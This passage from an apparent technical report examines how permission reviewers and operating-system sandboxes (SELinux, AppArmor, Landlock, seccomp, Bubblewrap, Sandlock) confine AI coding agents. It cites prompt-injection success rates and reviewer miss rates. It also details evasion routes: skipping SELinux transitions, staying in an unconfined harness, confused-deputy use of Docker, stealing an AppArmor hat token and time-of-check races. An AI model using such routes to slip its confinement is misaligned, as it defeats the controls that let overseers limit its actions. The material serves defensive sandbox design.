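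The 30% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where the user's goal was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ordinary work contains fewer such tasks, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to typical performance. But unclear requests are also where a second opinion would be most useful.

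OpenAI used synthetic cases because its traffic contains too few dangerous ones. This is a sensible way to test rare events, but the results depend on how closely the synthetic cases resemble real ones.

A test commissioned by Anthropic suggests that Auto-review reduces successful prompt injections but doesn't eliminate them. The firm Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% with no reviewer, so the agent's own resistance mattered more than the review. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

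OpenAI cautions that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Its testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review examines only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so it can't correct a sandbox that already allows too much.

A reviewer may also block dangerous actions but allow many unnecessary ones. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences would allow calls that a task didn't need, using AgentDojo's office and banking tasks. Claude Code's reviewer allowed 30% of the unnecessary calls its agent made, weighted by potential harm. A simple list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on arguments, allowed 36% in a similar test, and Progent's rules allowed about 10%. However, the reviewer rarely refused legitimate calls. A reviewing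 model is therefore useful for catching harmful requests, but it is a poor substitute for a sandbox that fits the task.

### Combining the three

One compromise is to let a model approve the safe requests and pass the doubtful ones to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

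| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules the participant wrote in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model passed all seven excess actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Fewer prompts saved time but didn't improve decisions. The rules did worst because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. The study probably overstates the danger, since nothing real was at stake and one of the actions was a harmless call to confirm a flight. But it shows that even a reviewer that flags every doubtful request offers limited protection if a person can approve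 them all.

Refusing the request and letting the agent look for another way is often better. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found one after four of the seven refusals. Rules can block actions that should never happen, and a reviewing model can judge the other requests. People can then concentrate on the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

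Whoever decides would also do better with evidence of what a command does. For example, `make clean && make` is meant to remove old build files and rebuild a program, but depending on the project's build instructions, it might delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of an isolated container and runs the command there. A reviewing model then reads a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted, and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

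In tests where a normal-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. It would suit `npm test`, whose effects should stay in the workspace. But restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has left the machine, so the tests ran with the network off. For a download, somebody still has to decide which hosts the command may contact.

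## How operating-system labels set the privileges of a new process

The operating system has to enforce the privileges a command is given while the command runs, no matter who chose them. One way to do this is with labels. The kernel attaches a label to every process and file, and checks those labels against a central set of rules whenever a process tries to open a file, run a program or use the network.

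Labels suit the test-and-download job because they can change when a new program starts. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents' code, points out that the kernel can detect when the job moves from installing packages to running tests, because the test runner starts with an execve call. SELinux, whose rules Ji and colleagues imitated in SEAgent, can change a process's label at that call.

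### The four fields of a security context

An SELinux label is called a security context. Here is a possible one for a process that runs a project's tests:

`system_u:system_r:agent_test_t:s0:c101,c202`

| Field | Value here | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User | `system_u` | an SELinux identity, separate from the login account, that limits the available roles |
| Role | `system_r` | limits which types a process may have |
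| Type | `agent_test_t` | determines most of what the process may do |
| Range | `s0:c101,c202` | a sensitivity level, `s0`, and two categories that can separate processes of the same type |

A file's context has the same fields. Its role is normally `object_r`, which has no real function, and its type describes what the file holds. For a process, the type is also called the domain. Red Hat's *Using SELinux* explains that the most common rules refer only to types and ignore the other fields. Each of these rules names the type of the process, the type of the object, the class of object and the permitted actions:

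```
allow agent_test_t agent_workspace_t:file { read write };
```

When a test opens `src/cart.js` in the workspace, the kernel first checks the ordinary Unix permissions, which allow the read because the test runs as the developer. SELinux then checks for a rule that lets `agent_test_t` read files of type `agent_workspace_t`, and the rule above does. If the test opens the developer's SSH key, the Unix permissions again allow the read. But the key has the type `ssh_home_t`, and no rule lets `agent_test_t` read files of that type. SELinux denies anything that no rule allows, so the read fails.

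SELinux labels the file, not its path, and checks the label of whatever file the process finally opens, so an agent gains nothing by replacing an approved path with a link. This protection depends on the labels being right. A new file normally takes the type of the folder it is in, so a private key that someone creates in the project's `certs` folder gets the workspace type, and the tests can read it. To prevent this, an administrator would have to give `certs` its own type.

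### From the agent's domain to the test domain

When a process forks, the child keeps its parent's domain, and it normally keeps that domain when it runs another program. The policy must allow any change of domain, which is called a domain transition.

In this example, the harness and most of its commands run in a domain named `agent_t`, which can use the network. The tests should run in `agent_test_t`, which can't. The administrator writes a small script, `run-tests`, that runs `npm test`, and gives the script the type `agent_test_exec_t`. The policy then needs these rules, apart from the declarations of the types themselves:

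```
allow agent_t agent_test_exec_t:file { read getattr execute };
allow agent_t agent_test_t:process transition;
allow agent_test_t agent_test_exec_t:file entrypoint;

type_transition agent_t agent_test_exec_t:process agent_test_t;
```

The `execute` permission lets the agent run the script, `transition` lets a process move from the agent's domain to the test domain, and `entrypoint` makes the script a valid way into the test domain. Gentoo Wiki's *How does a process get into a certain context* stresses that a transition can happen only if the policy grants all three. The last line, which grants no permissions, makes the transition automatic, so the agent can run the script without knowing anything about SELinux.

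Once the script runs in `agent_test_t`, it starts npm, which starts Node.js and the test runner. No rule moves them to another domain, so they all stay in the test domain. Unlike checks on tool calls, the domain's limits therefore cover programs that the harness never detects.

Suppose that hidden code in a test tries to send a file to an attacker's server, whose IP address it already has. The code first asks the kernel for a TCP socket. SELinux looks for a rule that gives `agent_test_t` the `create` permission for the class `tcp_socket`, finds none and returns an error before the code can contact the server.

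Many test suites start a small web server on the same machine, so a realistic policy may have to let the tests open sockets. The attack would then fail one step later, at `name_connect`, the permission to connect to a port of a given type. Web servers use ports of type `http_port_t`, and only `agent_t` would have a rule for those. However, `name_connect` doesn't restrict the host, so a rule that lets the tests reach their own server on port 3000 also lets them reach an attacker's server on port 3000.

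These rules also can't limit a download to npm's registry, because an attacker's website uses the same port. Red Hat (2026) notes that lists of IP addresses are hard to maintain because the services that agents use change their addresses often, and recommends filtering by domain name instead. A proxy can do that, while SELinux ensures that the process can connect only to the proxy.

#### How the agent can avoid the transition

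The automatic rule takes effect only when the agent executes `run-tests` directly. Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS* warns that if a process runs `/bin/sh` with a script's name as an argument, the kernel detects only that the shell has started, not which script it will run. If the agent enters `sh run-tests` or `npm test`, the tests therefore run in `agent_t`, with network access. This can happen without any bad intention, since `npm test` is the obvious command.

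A safer design gives the agent's usual domain few privileges and requires a transition for more. The usual domain, `agent_t`, has no network access, while a separate domain, `agent_download_t`, can connect to the proxy. The only entry point to `agent_download_t` is a script that installs packages. An agent that avoids the script therefore stays without network access, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

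The `entrypoint` permission matters much more in this version, because it lets the agent use the extra privilege only through the administrator's script. Without that restriction, the agent could start any program in the download domain, including one an attacker had planted. The agent must not be able to edit the script, and the script must check its arguments carefully, because it is now a possible confused deputy. The script should also turn off packages' install scripts, which would otherwise run in the download domain.

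### Requesting a context for the next program

An automatic transition depends on which file a process executes, not on its arguments. `npm test` and `npm install dayjs` both execute npm, so a `type_transition` rule can't give them different domains unless each runs through its own script. The harness can distinguish the two commands before starting them, and SELinux lets it request a domain explicitly.

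A harness could use this to enforce a model's declaration. Suppose the model declares that an npm command needs access only to the workspace. The harness translates this into a context with the type `agent_test_t` and forks a child process. The child passes the context to `setexeccon` and then calls `execve` to run npm. According to the Linux manual page *getexeccon(3)*, the request applies only to the next `execve` and then resets, so npm's children don't inherit a request they might misuse.

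The kernel still applies the policy. The process needs the `setexec` permission to request a domain, and then the same `execute`, `transition` and `entrypoint` permissions as before. It doesn't need the `type_transition` rule, because it has named the domain itself. In this case the policy would have to make npm's file an entry point to the test domain. If any of the permissions is missing, execve fails and npm doesn't start. If a model's output led the harness to request `unconfined_t`, a domain with almost no restrictions, the result would be an error.

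The harness must also check that `setexeccon` succeeded. If the call fails, for example because of a misspelled type, and the harness continues anyway, `execve` follows the default rules. The tests would then run in the agent's own domain, while the harness would record that they ran in the narrower one.

People can make the same request from a terminal with the `runcon` command:

```
runcon -t agent_test_t npm test
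```

The `-t` option of `runcon` changes only the type field of the context. According to the Linux manual pages' *runcon(1)*, only carefully chosen contexts are likely to work, because the fields must be valid in combination.

Both methods set an attribute of the process that the kernel reads at execve. *Linux Security Modules* (Schaufler, 2023) documents a more general Linux system call for this, `lsm_set_self_attr`. The call takes the name of an attribute and a context, and works with several security systems, including SELinux and AppArmor. A process can use it only on itself, so a harness has to make the call in the child process, between fork and execve.

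#### Changing the context of a running process

A process can also change its own context without starting a new program, by calling `setcon`. The policy must grant it the permissions `setcurrent` and `dyntransition`. A harness might do this to read its configuration with full privileges and then continue with fewer.

The Linux manual pages' *getcon(3)* advises against using `setcon` to change a running process's context where a program can use `setexeccon` and `execve` instead. With `execve`, the kernel replaces the process's memory. After `setcon`, the process keeps its memory, including any passwords it has read and any code an attacker has inserted, so the separation between the old and new contexts depends on the whole program behaving correctly.

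Open files are less of a problem, because SELinux checks permission again each time the process uses them. A process that opened an SSH key before the change can keep reading it only if the new domain has permission. Because threads share memory, a thread in a multithreaded program can change only to a context whose permissions are a subset of its old context's.

### Why a request from an unconfined session does little

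A process can request any context, but the policy determines which requests succeed. Declaring a context is therefore safe only if the policy restricts the process that declares it. An agent's maximum privileges are everything its starting domain allows, plus everything allowed in the domains it can reach from there, directly or in several steps.

On Red Hat's systems, an ordinary login session normally runs in the `unconfined_t` domain, and so does an agent that a developer starts from a terminal in that session. If the harness runs `runcon -t agent_test_t npm test`, the tests run in the narrower `agent_test_t` domain, but the harness stays in `unconfined_t`. Any later command that doesn't declare a domain also runs in `unconfined_t`. A model that has read planted instructions can therefore avoid the restriction by not declaring a domain, without having to defeat SELinux.

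The test process might also move from `agent_test_t` back to `unconfined_t` or to another broad domain. It would need permission to make that transition and a program that is an entry point to the new domain. SELinux grants neither by default, but policies are large, policy writers often use macros that grant many permissions at once, and a path may lead through several domains that each look harmless. Entry-point restrictions can't be relied on to block the last step. The Linux manual page *unconfined_notrans_selinux(8)* describes an unconfined domain that accepts practically every type of file as an entry point, so the `transition` permission is the only real barrier to it.

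An administrator can check for such paths with a tool described in the Linux manual pages' *sepolicy-transition(8)*. Given a source and a target, it lists every route between them:

```
sepolicy transition -s agent_test_t -t unconfined_t
```

The policy can also contain an assertion that no such rule exists:

```
neverallow agent_test_t ~agent_test_t:process { transition dyntransition };
```

The sign `~` means every type except the one named, so the line forbids any rule that would let a process leave the test domain. According to Chromium, `neverallow` makes the policy fail to compile if another rule contradicts it, but denies nothing while the system is running. The compile-time check protects against a colleague later adding a rule that is too broad.

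To confine the harness as well, the administrator has to change how it starts. A system service can start it directly in `agent_t`, or the developer can run it under a separate account that the administrator has assigned to a confined SELinux user. Red Hat gives the example of `user_u`, whose processes normally can't run `sudo` or `su`. Even then, a test can write a script into the workspace, and the developer may later run it from an unconfined terminal. Transition rules don't prevent this, because the developer's own session starts the script.

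### What no_new_privs does to a transition

The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that the no_new_privs attribute stops execve from adding privilege, that every child process inherits it, and that no process can unset it. Agent sandboxes often use it because Linux requires it before an unprivileged process may install a seccomp filter, which restricts the system calls a process can make.

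According to the documentation, once no_new_privs is set, security systems such as SELinux won't loosen their restrictions at execve, but they might not tighten them either. If a harness sets no_new_privs, tests that are supposed to move into a narrower domain may never do so.

What happens depends on how the process requested the change. Smalley (2014), in *selinux*, the mailing list for SELinux's developers, posted a patch whose code shows the difference:

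| Request | Policy permits this transition under no_new_privs | Policy doesn't permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, with `setexeccon` or `runcon` | program starts in the new domain | execve fails |
| Automatic, from a `type_transition` rule | program starts in the new domain | program starts in the old domain |

The bottom right-hand case is the dangerous one because the tests pass and their output doesn't show that they ran with the agent's network access. An explicit request is safer because the command fails and somebody notices.

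SELinux also checks the `execute_no_trans` permission before starting a program without a change of domain. The example policy gives `agent_t` the `execute` permission on the `run-tests` script but not `execute_no_trans`. If no_new_privs blocks the transition, the script therefore fails to start instead of running in the wrong domain. Adding `execute_no_trans` to clear this error would remove the protection.

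#### Which transitions the policy can permit

Smalley's 2014 patch permitted transitions under no_new_privs only when the new domain is bounded by the old one, meaning that SELinux guarantees:

**permissions of new domain ⊆ permissions of old domain**

Such a transition can't add privilege, so it doesn't conflict with the guarantee of no_new_privs. A policy author declares the relation with a `typebounds` statement, SELinux's closest equivalent to a declaration that can only reduce maximum privileges. Without it, a transition replaces the old domain's permissions with the new domain's, which may be fewer, more or different.

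Bounded domains proved impractical for most system services. By 2017, systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, was setting no_new_privs for more and more of them, which stopped their domain transitions from working. Package maintainers had to turn off systemd's protections to keep SELinux's protections. Smalley (2017) explained in *selinux* that bounding all those services would mean giving each parent domain every permission that any of its descendants needed. If one descendant needed permission to execute memory it had written, which is useful to attackers, all of its ancestors would need that permission too.

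The patch therefore introduced a permission called `nnp_transition`, which lets an author approve a particular transition under no_new_privs even if the new domain isn't bounded. For the example, the rule would be:

```
allow agent_t agent_test_t:process2 nnp_transition;
```

Vrabec (2017) describes how Red Hat added rules of this kind to its own policy for systemd's services.

Smalley warned that, under the new permission, the old domain can install a seccomp filter before the transition and the new program will inherit it. The filter can make chosen system calls fail or return false results, which might trick the new program into misbehaving. An administrator should be willing to grant `nnp_transition` for an agent's tests, where there is little risk because they run in a narrower domain and the agent has nothing to gain by tricking them. The administrator should be reluctant to grant it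 for the download domain, which has a privilege that the agent lacks.

Another solution is to make the domain transition before setting no_new_privs and installing the filter. ChromeOS starts many of its services through minijail, a launcher that applies several restrictions, and ran into the same conflict on older kernels. Chromium's recommended arrangement uses minijail twice. The outer copy applies most of the restrictions and starts the inner copy, which starts the service. The service changes domain as it starts, and minijail's code inside it then sets no_new_privs and installs the filter. A harness can follow the same order by having a small trusted launcher in the new domain apply the remaining restrictions after the transition.

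The blocking effect is sometimes useful. GNU's *runcon* suggests running `setpriv --no-new-privs runcon` to keep a command from getting a context with more privileges than it would normally have. A harness that passes on contexts from a model could start commands this way, as long as the policy doesn't grant `nnp_transition` to a broader domain.

### Separating two agents in the same domain

Two agents that do the same kind of work would normally share a domain, so the rule that lets `agent_t` write to `agent_workspace_t` also lets each agent write to the other's workspace. An administrator could prevent this by defining a new pair of types for every agent, but using the categories in the last field of the context is much easier.

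Suppose the harness starts one agent with the range `s0:c101,c202` and another with `s0:c303,c404`, and labels each workspace to match. SELinux then requires, in addition to the rule about types:

**categories of the file ⊆ categories of the process**

The first agent can open its own files. When it tries to open a file in the second agent's workspace, the type rule allows it, but the process has neither `c303` nor `c404`, so the kernel denies access. Container software on Red Hat's systems separates containers the same way, giving each a different pair of categories. Red Hat's standard policy has 1,024 categories, which make 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs, enough for any one machine.

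The separation has gaps. A file without categories passes the category check for every process, so a shared npm cache at plain `s0` would be open to both agents, and one could plant a package there for the other to install. In Red Hat's policy, the check applies only to domains that the policy marks for it, so the author of `agent_t` has to add that mark.

An agent must not be able to choose its own categories either. *Security Enhanced Linux*, an older guide, describes categories such as "PatientRecord" that users add to data at their own discretion, which makes sense for people organising their files. An agent's harness should instead assign the categories, and the policy should prevent commands from changing them.

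### AppArmor's profiles and hats

AppArmor, the usual alternative to SELinux on Ubuntu, attaches to a program a profile that lists, by path, the files the program may use. It doesn't label every file, so its profiles are much easier to read. A profile for the tests could list the workspace folder and leave out `~/.ssh`.

A process can request another profile in two ways, which AppArmor's *aa_change_profile(2)* describes. The function `aa_change_profile` takes effect immediately, like SELinux's `setcon`. The function `aa_change_onexec` waits for the next execve, like `setexeccon`, and overrides any automatic transition in the current profile. If the process already has a profile, that profile must contain a rule for the change, such as:

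```
change_profile -> agent_tests,
```

An unconfined process can switch profiles without a rule that permits it. After switching, a process can return only if the new profile has a rule that names the old one. If `agent_tests` omits that rule, the tests can't switch back. When a harness starts unconfined, AppArmor has the same weakness as SELinux. The tests are restricted, but the harness can start its next command with any profile or none.

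A harness should prefer `aa_change_onexec`, which waits until execve to change the profile, over `aa_change_profile`, which changes it immediately. After an immediate change, files that the process has already opened may stay usable, so programmers should close them first, according to the manual. Waiting for execve also clears sensitive data from memory. If a confined process has set no_new_privs, `aa_change_profile` returns an error, so the harness can at least detect that the change didn't happen.

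AppArmor lets a program switch temporarily to a subprofile, called a hat. According to *aa_change_hat(2)*, the program picks a random 64-bit token and passes it to the kernel with the name of a hat. It then does its risky work under the hat's rules. To return to its original profile, it must present the same token. If the token is wrong, the kernel refuses and in most cases kills the process, so an attacker can't keep guessing.

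The manual's example is a web server that interprets a user's script and then returns to its normal work. A harness could treat a plug-in the same way. But the script shares the program's memory, and the manual warns that hats don't isolate parts of a program from each other. If the script can run arbitrary machine code, it can search the memory for the token and use it to leave the hat. Hats therefore suit code that can't read the program's memory freely, such as a script in a well-isolated interpreter. For `npm test`, a separate process with its own profile is the better choice.

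### Windows integrity levels

Windows uses a much simpler label. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes the main levels as low, medium, high and system. Ordinary programs run at medium, and programs that a user starts as an administrator run at high. Windows compares the level of a process with the level of the object it tries to use. By default, a process can't write to an object with a higher level, even if the object's ordinary permissions would allow it.

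A new process normally gets its parent's level. If the program's file has a lower level, the process gets that instead:

**level of new process = min(level of parent, level of program file)**

A parent can also start a child at a lower level. It copies its access token, which records its identity and privileges, lowers the level in the copy and starts the child with that copy. The parent can't use this method to go above its own level, so Windows needs no policy file that lists permitted transitions. The method is hard to get wrong, which makes it attractive for a harness that enforces a model's declaration.

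The protection is narrow, though. If a harness runs the tests at the low level, they can't change the developer's startup files, which are at medium. But they also can't write to the workspace until someone lowers its level, and then any other low-level program with ordinary permission to write there can do so too. Reading is a bigger problem, because the default rule restricts only writing. Hidden code in the tests could read the developer's SSH key and send it to an attacker, since integrity levels don't control network connections.

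Integrity levels protect a system from damage by a less trusted process, but they do little to keep secrets from it. Windows has a rule that stops a process from reading anything at a higher level, and uses it to protect process memory, but someone would have to apply it to every private file. As with SELinux's `setcon` and AppArmor's hats, lowering the level of a single thread does not create a real boundary, because the threads of a process share memory, and Microsoft recommends using a separate process instead.

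### Agents that run under SELinux

There are few first-hand accounts of agents running under SELinux. The most specific comes from PuzzlePod, a system that controls what agents may change on a Linux machine. It runs the agent in a container, stores the agent's changes in a temporary layer, and applies fixed rules to determine which changes to keep. It can also allow or block individual attempts to start a program or open a connection. SELinux provides one of the underlying restrictions.

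PuzzlePod originally used a single domain, `puzzlepod_t`, for both the background program that manages the agents and the sandbox in which they run. A later change kept `puzzlepod_t` for the manager and gave the sandbox its own domain, `puzzlepod_agent_t`. All the `neverallow` rules now apply only to the agent's domain. The developers presumably made the split because the manager has to set up containers and resource limits, and the agent must not be able to do either. While both had the same label, every permission for the manager was also a permission for the agent, and a `neverallow` rule that forbade it would have contradicted the rule that granted it.

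Any harness holds the key to the model's service and can start processes with different privileges, but the commands it runs need neither the key nor that ability. The `agent_t` domain in the worked example would therefore be a poor choice in practice, because it contained both the harness and its commands. It would be safer to give the harness its own domain and allow transitions from it to a few command domains, but not back.

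PuzzlePod's change notes show how its developers arranged the domains, but not how many attacks the policy stops. Red Hat's account of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, doesn't measure this either. It lists SELinux as one of several layers, alongside seccomp filters and Landlock, which restricts access to files. This seems the right role for SELinux. Red Hat also warns that the default security profiles for containers are often too permissive for agents, since they let an agent run any program and delete files, so a container with an SELinux label isn't necessarily well confined.

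### The cost of writing policy

Red Hat lets administrators either run a custom application in `unconfined_service_t`, a domain with few restrictions, or write a new policy for it. The first option takes no effort, which is probably why it is common.

The author of an SELinux policy usually starts by creating a new domain for the program and marking it permissive, so that SELinux logs each action it would have denied but doesn't block it. The author then runs the program, reads the log and adds rules until the entries stop. The `audit2allow` tool can turn the log entries into rules. Red Hat's *Quick start to write a custom SELinux policy* says that authors must check each suggestion so that the policy doesn't become too loose.

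This method works well for a web server, which does the same things every day, but less well for an agent. A log from one project's tests won't cover the next project's, which may start a database or a browser. The log also records everything the process tried, including the actions of any hostile code. If a malicious package reads an SSH key during the permissive period, `audit2allow` will suggest a rule that permits the read, and the policy's author has to recognise that entry among hundreds of legitimate ones.

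Even specialists find parts of the language difficult. Kernel developer Andy Lutomirski reviewed and approved the 2014 patch on bounded transitions but admitted he had not tested it: "I don't have the slightest clue how to write a bounded transition rule". PuzzlePod's developers had to remove a duplicate type declaration and an invalid macro from their policy.

The rules then have to be updated as the software changes. Fedora lets a product's maintainers ship its policy in the same package, so an update can change both without waiting for the distribution's next policy release. That would help with the harness, because its developers know what access it needs, but not with the commands the agent runs, because the access they need depends on each user's projects.

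A practical policy would therefore define a few command domains that many tasks can share, such as one for work without a network and one for downloads through a proxy. The model or the harness could choose one for each call. These domains are coarser than a permission profile, in which a developer can name a single folder or host. Developers also can't add a domain on their own, because loading a new policy module requires root access and changes the rules for the whole machine.

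## Restrictions a process places on itself and its children

Most agent products use a lighter mechanism than SELinux, in which a process gives up privileges for itself and its descendants before it runs a command, with no way to regain them. This needs no file labels and usually no administrator. The restriction ends when the process does, so a harness can choose new limits for each command.

Linux has three mechanisms that a process can use to restrict itself and its children. Landlock restricts access to files and network ports, seccomp filters requests to the kernel, and namespaces give a process its own view of the disk or the network. On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job.

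### Launching a command with Landlock

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents how a process restricts itself. To run `npm test`, the harness forks, and the child then takes four steps:

1. It creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files, writing files and making TCP connections. Landlock will deny these actions unless a rule allows them.
2. It adds rules that allow reading and running programs in `/usr`, and reading and writing in the workspace. It adds no network rule. (A real ruleset would need a few more folders, such as `/tmp`.)
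3. It sets no_new_privs and calls `landlock_restrict_self`, which puts the ruleset into force.
4. It calls execve to run npm.

Node.js, the test runner and everything they start inherit the restrictions. When a test opens `src/cart.js`, the workspace rule allows it. No rule allows access to the SSH key in `~/.ssh`, so the kernel blocks attempts to open it.

Landlock allows any action that the ruleset doesn't list. If a ruleset controls TCP but not UDP, another common network protocol, hidden code in a test could still send data out over UDP. Landlock couldn't restrict UDP until version 10 of its interface. Its network rules, like SELinux's, specify ports rather than hosts, so they can't limit the download to the registry. Landlock also can't yet control some file operations, including changes to a file's ordinary permissions, so tests that can't read the SSH key could still make it readable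 to other users of the machine.

Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, not at each use as SELinux does, so files that were open before the restriction remain usable. A harness therefore has to close any sensitive files before it runs the command.

Salaün advises programs running on an older kernel to check which restrictions are available and apply those. That makes sense when the goal is some protection against a program's own bugs. It is a poor choice for a harness that has told the user the tests have no network access, because the user will rely on a limit that may not exist. Sandlock, the sandbox for agents' code, refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12.

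### Why a restricted process can't widen its limits

A process can call `landlock_restrict_self` more than once, and each call adds a layer. Within a layer, rules add up, so one matching rule is enough to allow an action. Between layers, every layer must allow it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock LSM*, describes the result as an intersection:

**effective privilege = layer 1 ∩ layer 2 ∩ … ∩ layer n**

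If the harness limits the tests to the workspace and a hostile test script then adds a layer that allows the whole disk, the script can still access only the workspace. The kernel can let any process use Landlock without checking whether its rules are sensible, because the worst a process can do is restrict itself too much. Each process can have at most 16 layers. If a call to add another fails, the harness should refuse to start the command.

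This property also means that nobody can give a running command more access. If a test turns out to need the registry and the developer approves, the harness has to start a new process from outside the sandbox, with a wider ruleset. The harness must therefore keep every privilege it may need to grant. When a request is approved, Codex adds the requested permissions to those of its default sandbox, then launches the command with the combined set.

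A harness could use the intersection to enforce a ceiling. It would restrict itself to the ceiling at startup, and each child would then restrict itself further to what the model declared. The kernel would allow only what both the ceiling and the declaration permit, so a bug in the harness's calculation couldn't give a command more than the ceiling. Sandlock supports this arrangement, since an agent's software can apply Sandlock's file and port limits to itself. The drawback is that even the developer would have to restart the harness to approve anything beyond the ceiling.

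Descendants inherit the limits, but programs that were already running do not. If the tests can contact the Docker service, they could use it as a confused deputy by having it start a container with access to the whole disk. Landlock version 9 and later can block connections to the named local sockets that such services use. Zed stops sandboxed commands from opening such sockets, and on macOS it also blocks the system services that can launch programs outside the sandbox. Landlock also prevents a restricted process from using debugging calls to take over a less restricted one, such as the harness.

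### Filtering system calls with seccomp

A program makes a system call to have the kernel do something, such as open a file or create a network socket. With seccomp, a process can install a filter that runs before each of its system calls and allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, child processes inherit the filter. If a process has several filters, the strictest result applies, so a child can't loosen its parent's limits here either.

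The filter receives the system call's number and arguments, but it can't follow pointers, which are arguments that give only the data's location in memory. The call that creates a socket takes plain numbers, so a filter can block all internet sockets. The call that opens a file takes a pointer to the path, so the filter can't tell `src/cart.js` from an SSH key. This restriction is deliberate, because if a filter could read the path from memory, another thread might change it after the check and before the kernel used it.

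System call filtering is mainly used to keep a program away from parts of the kernel it doesn't need, where a bug might let an attacker take control. The documentation warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox". A filter can also pause a call and let another process decide how to handle it, which Sandlock relies on.

### Giving a process a smaller view with Bubblewrap

A namespace gives a process its own version of some system resource, such as the file system, the network or the list of running processes. Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, sets up namespaces and then runs a program inside them. A simplified command for the tests, based on the options in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, looks like this:

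```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/dev/code/shop /home/dev/code/shop \
  --ro-bind /home/dev/code/shop/.git /home/dev/code/shop/.git \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
  --proc /proc \
  npm test
```

The first option makes the whole disk visible but read-only. The second makes the workspace writable, and the third makes the project's Git data read-only again. The `--unshare-net` option puts the tests in a network namespace with no outside connection, so code can't reach an attacker's server even if it knows the IP address. The `--unshare-pid` option hides the developer's other processes from the tests. Inside the namespaces, Codex's helper program sets `no_new_privs`, installs a seccomp filter for network calls and then runs the command.

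Bubblewrap can express exceptions that are awkward in Landlock, because each of its options can override an earlier one for part of the disk. Landlock's rules can only grant access, so a ruleset that opens the workspace can't also close the `certs` folder inside it. The harness would have to allow every other folder separately. OpenAI keeps an older Landlock mode in Codex but uses Bubblewrap for profiles with such exceptions.

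When a profile denies files by pattern, such as every file that ends in `.env`, Codex searches for matching files before it launches the command and hides each one it finds. A matching file that appears while the command is running would presumably stay readable until the next launch.

Codex also has to protect files that don't exist yet. If a project has no `.codex` folder, a command could create one and fill it with settings for the next session. Codex prevents this by placing an empty device over the missing path.

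On macOS, the harness runs the command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program and passes that program a Seatbelt profile, a text that lists what the command may do. Codex can generate a different profile for each call, so it can change the limits without altering permissions on the disk.

### Sandlock: fixed rules in the kernel, other decisions in a supervisor

Landlock and seccomp can't decide everything. Neither can restrict a command to one host, for example. *Sandlock* describes a way to fill such gaps without root access. It enforces each limit at the earliest point where enough information is available:

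| Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| Folders the command may read or write | Landlock |
| TCP ports, when no host or web rule applies | Landlock |
| System calls the command may never make | seccomp |
| Particular hosts | supervisor |
| Web requests, by method, host and path | supervisor, through a local proxy |
| Number of processes and amount of memory | supervisor |

The supervisor runs in the parent process. After the fork, the child restricts itself and waits until the supervisor is connected before calling execve, so none of the command's code runs unsupervised. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a limit reliably, Sandlock denies the operation.

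For the download, the policy might allow only `registry.npmjs.org`. Sandlock looks up the registry's IP addresses once, at startup, and keeps using them, so an attacker can't point the name at a different server later. It can also limit web requests to certain paths on the registry. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies, because Sandlock's proxy has to decrypt the requests to read them.

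#### Arguments that change after the check

When npm tries to connect, seccomp pauses the call and Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination address from npm's memory. The supervisor checks the copy, then uses it to make the connection itself on a duplicate of npm's socket. If it let npm's call continue after the check, the kernel would read the address from memory again, and by then another thread could have replaced it with an attacker's. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use bug.

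For execve, Sandlock lets the original call continue, so the kernel reads the arguments from the child's memory a second time. Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change that memory, and refuses the call if it can't. It leaves file paths to Landlock rather than inspecting them this way.

A harness can add a function that receives the arguments of each execve and tightens the limits while the command runs. If one command installs packages and then tests them, the function could remove network access when the test runner starts. *Sandlock* warns against relying on program-name matches for security, because hostile code can rename a program or do the same work itself. An install script could also keep its network access by never starting the test runner. For the example job, it is safer to launch the download and the tests as separate commands with separate limits.

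#### Stages with different limits

Sandlock can also pipe commands together and set different limits for each. In one example, `cat` reads a private file and passes the text to `tr`, which converts it to capitals. Only `cat` has permission to open the file, so an attacker who took over `tr` would get the text that came through the pipe but couldn't read anything else in the file's folder.

This arrangement can break up Willison's lethal trifecta. One stage can process a stranger's web page without network access, while another has network access but never receives the page. Prompt injection in the first stage then can't send anything out directly. But the pipe can still carry a malicious instruction to the next stage, and Sandlock doesn't check whether the work is divided sensibly.

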